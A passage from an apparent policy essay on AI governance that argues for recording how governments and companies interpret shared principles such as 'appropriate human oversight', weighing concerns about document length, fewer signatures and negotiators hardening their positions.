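Length is a fair objection to such a record. Eleven entries would run to several pages, and somebody would have to keep them up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison of 247 controls with five frameworks required 1,235 judgments, and some will need revising whenever a framework changes. A short list with the record attached would be easier to use, but people may then quote only the list. Later writers mostly dropped the four divergences that Jobin and colleagues reported, although judges do look up the reporters' notes behind an American restatement. It would be safer to put the main disagreement in the same sentence as the principle.

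There is also some evidence that more detailed documents get fewer signatures. Whittlestone and colleagues cite industry commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to hold people to account but have "many dissenters". Similarly, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that the Hiroshima reporting scheme's flexible format let many kinds of organisation take part but made their reports hard to compare. According to OECD (2026), the version of the scheme launched in May 2026 is meant to broaden participation further, especially among smaller firms.

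This evidence counts more against definite rules than against records of disagreement. A government that signs "appropriate human oversight" and states that it reads this as a monthly review commits to less than one that signs a rule requiring approval of every decision. Countries have joined the sales convention while declaring which parts they would not apply. Some governments will still refuse to state their interpretation because they want the freedom that an undefined term gives them. In that case, a reviewer can compile the record from public statements, as Pielemeier and colleagues did for the five companies, without asking anyone to sign it.

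The risk of hardening positions is greatest during negotiations. An official may be embarrassed to give up a reading they have put in writing. People who used the Habermas Machine wrote down their opinions at the start and still moved closer together, but they had no voters or shareholders to answer to. Negotiators could keep the record private until they finish, or list the readings without names. If they never add the names, though, nobody outside the negotiations can hold a government or company to the reading it gave. Dating each entry would make it easier to change positions, since a company could add a new reading without having to defend or deny the old one.
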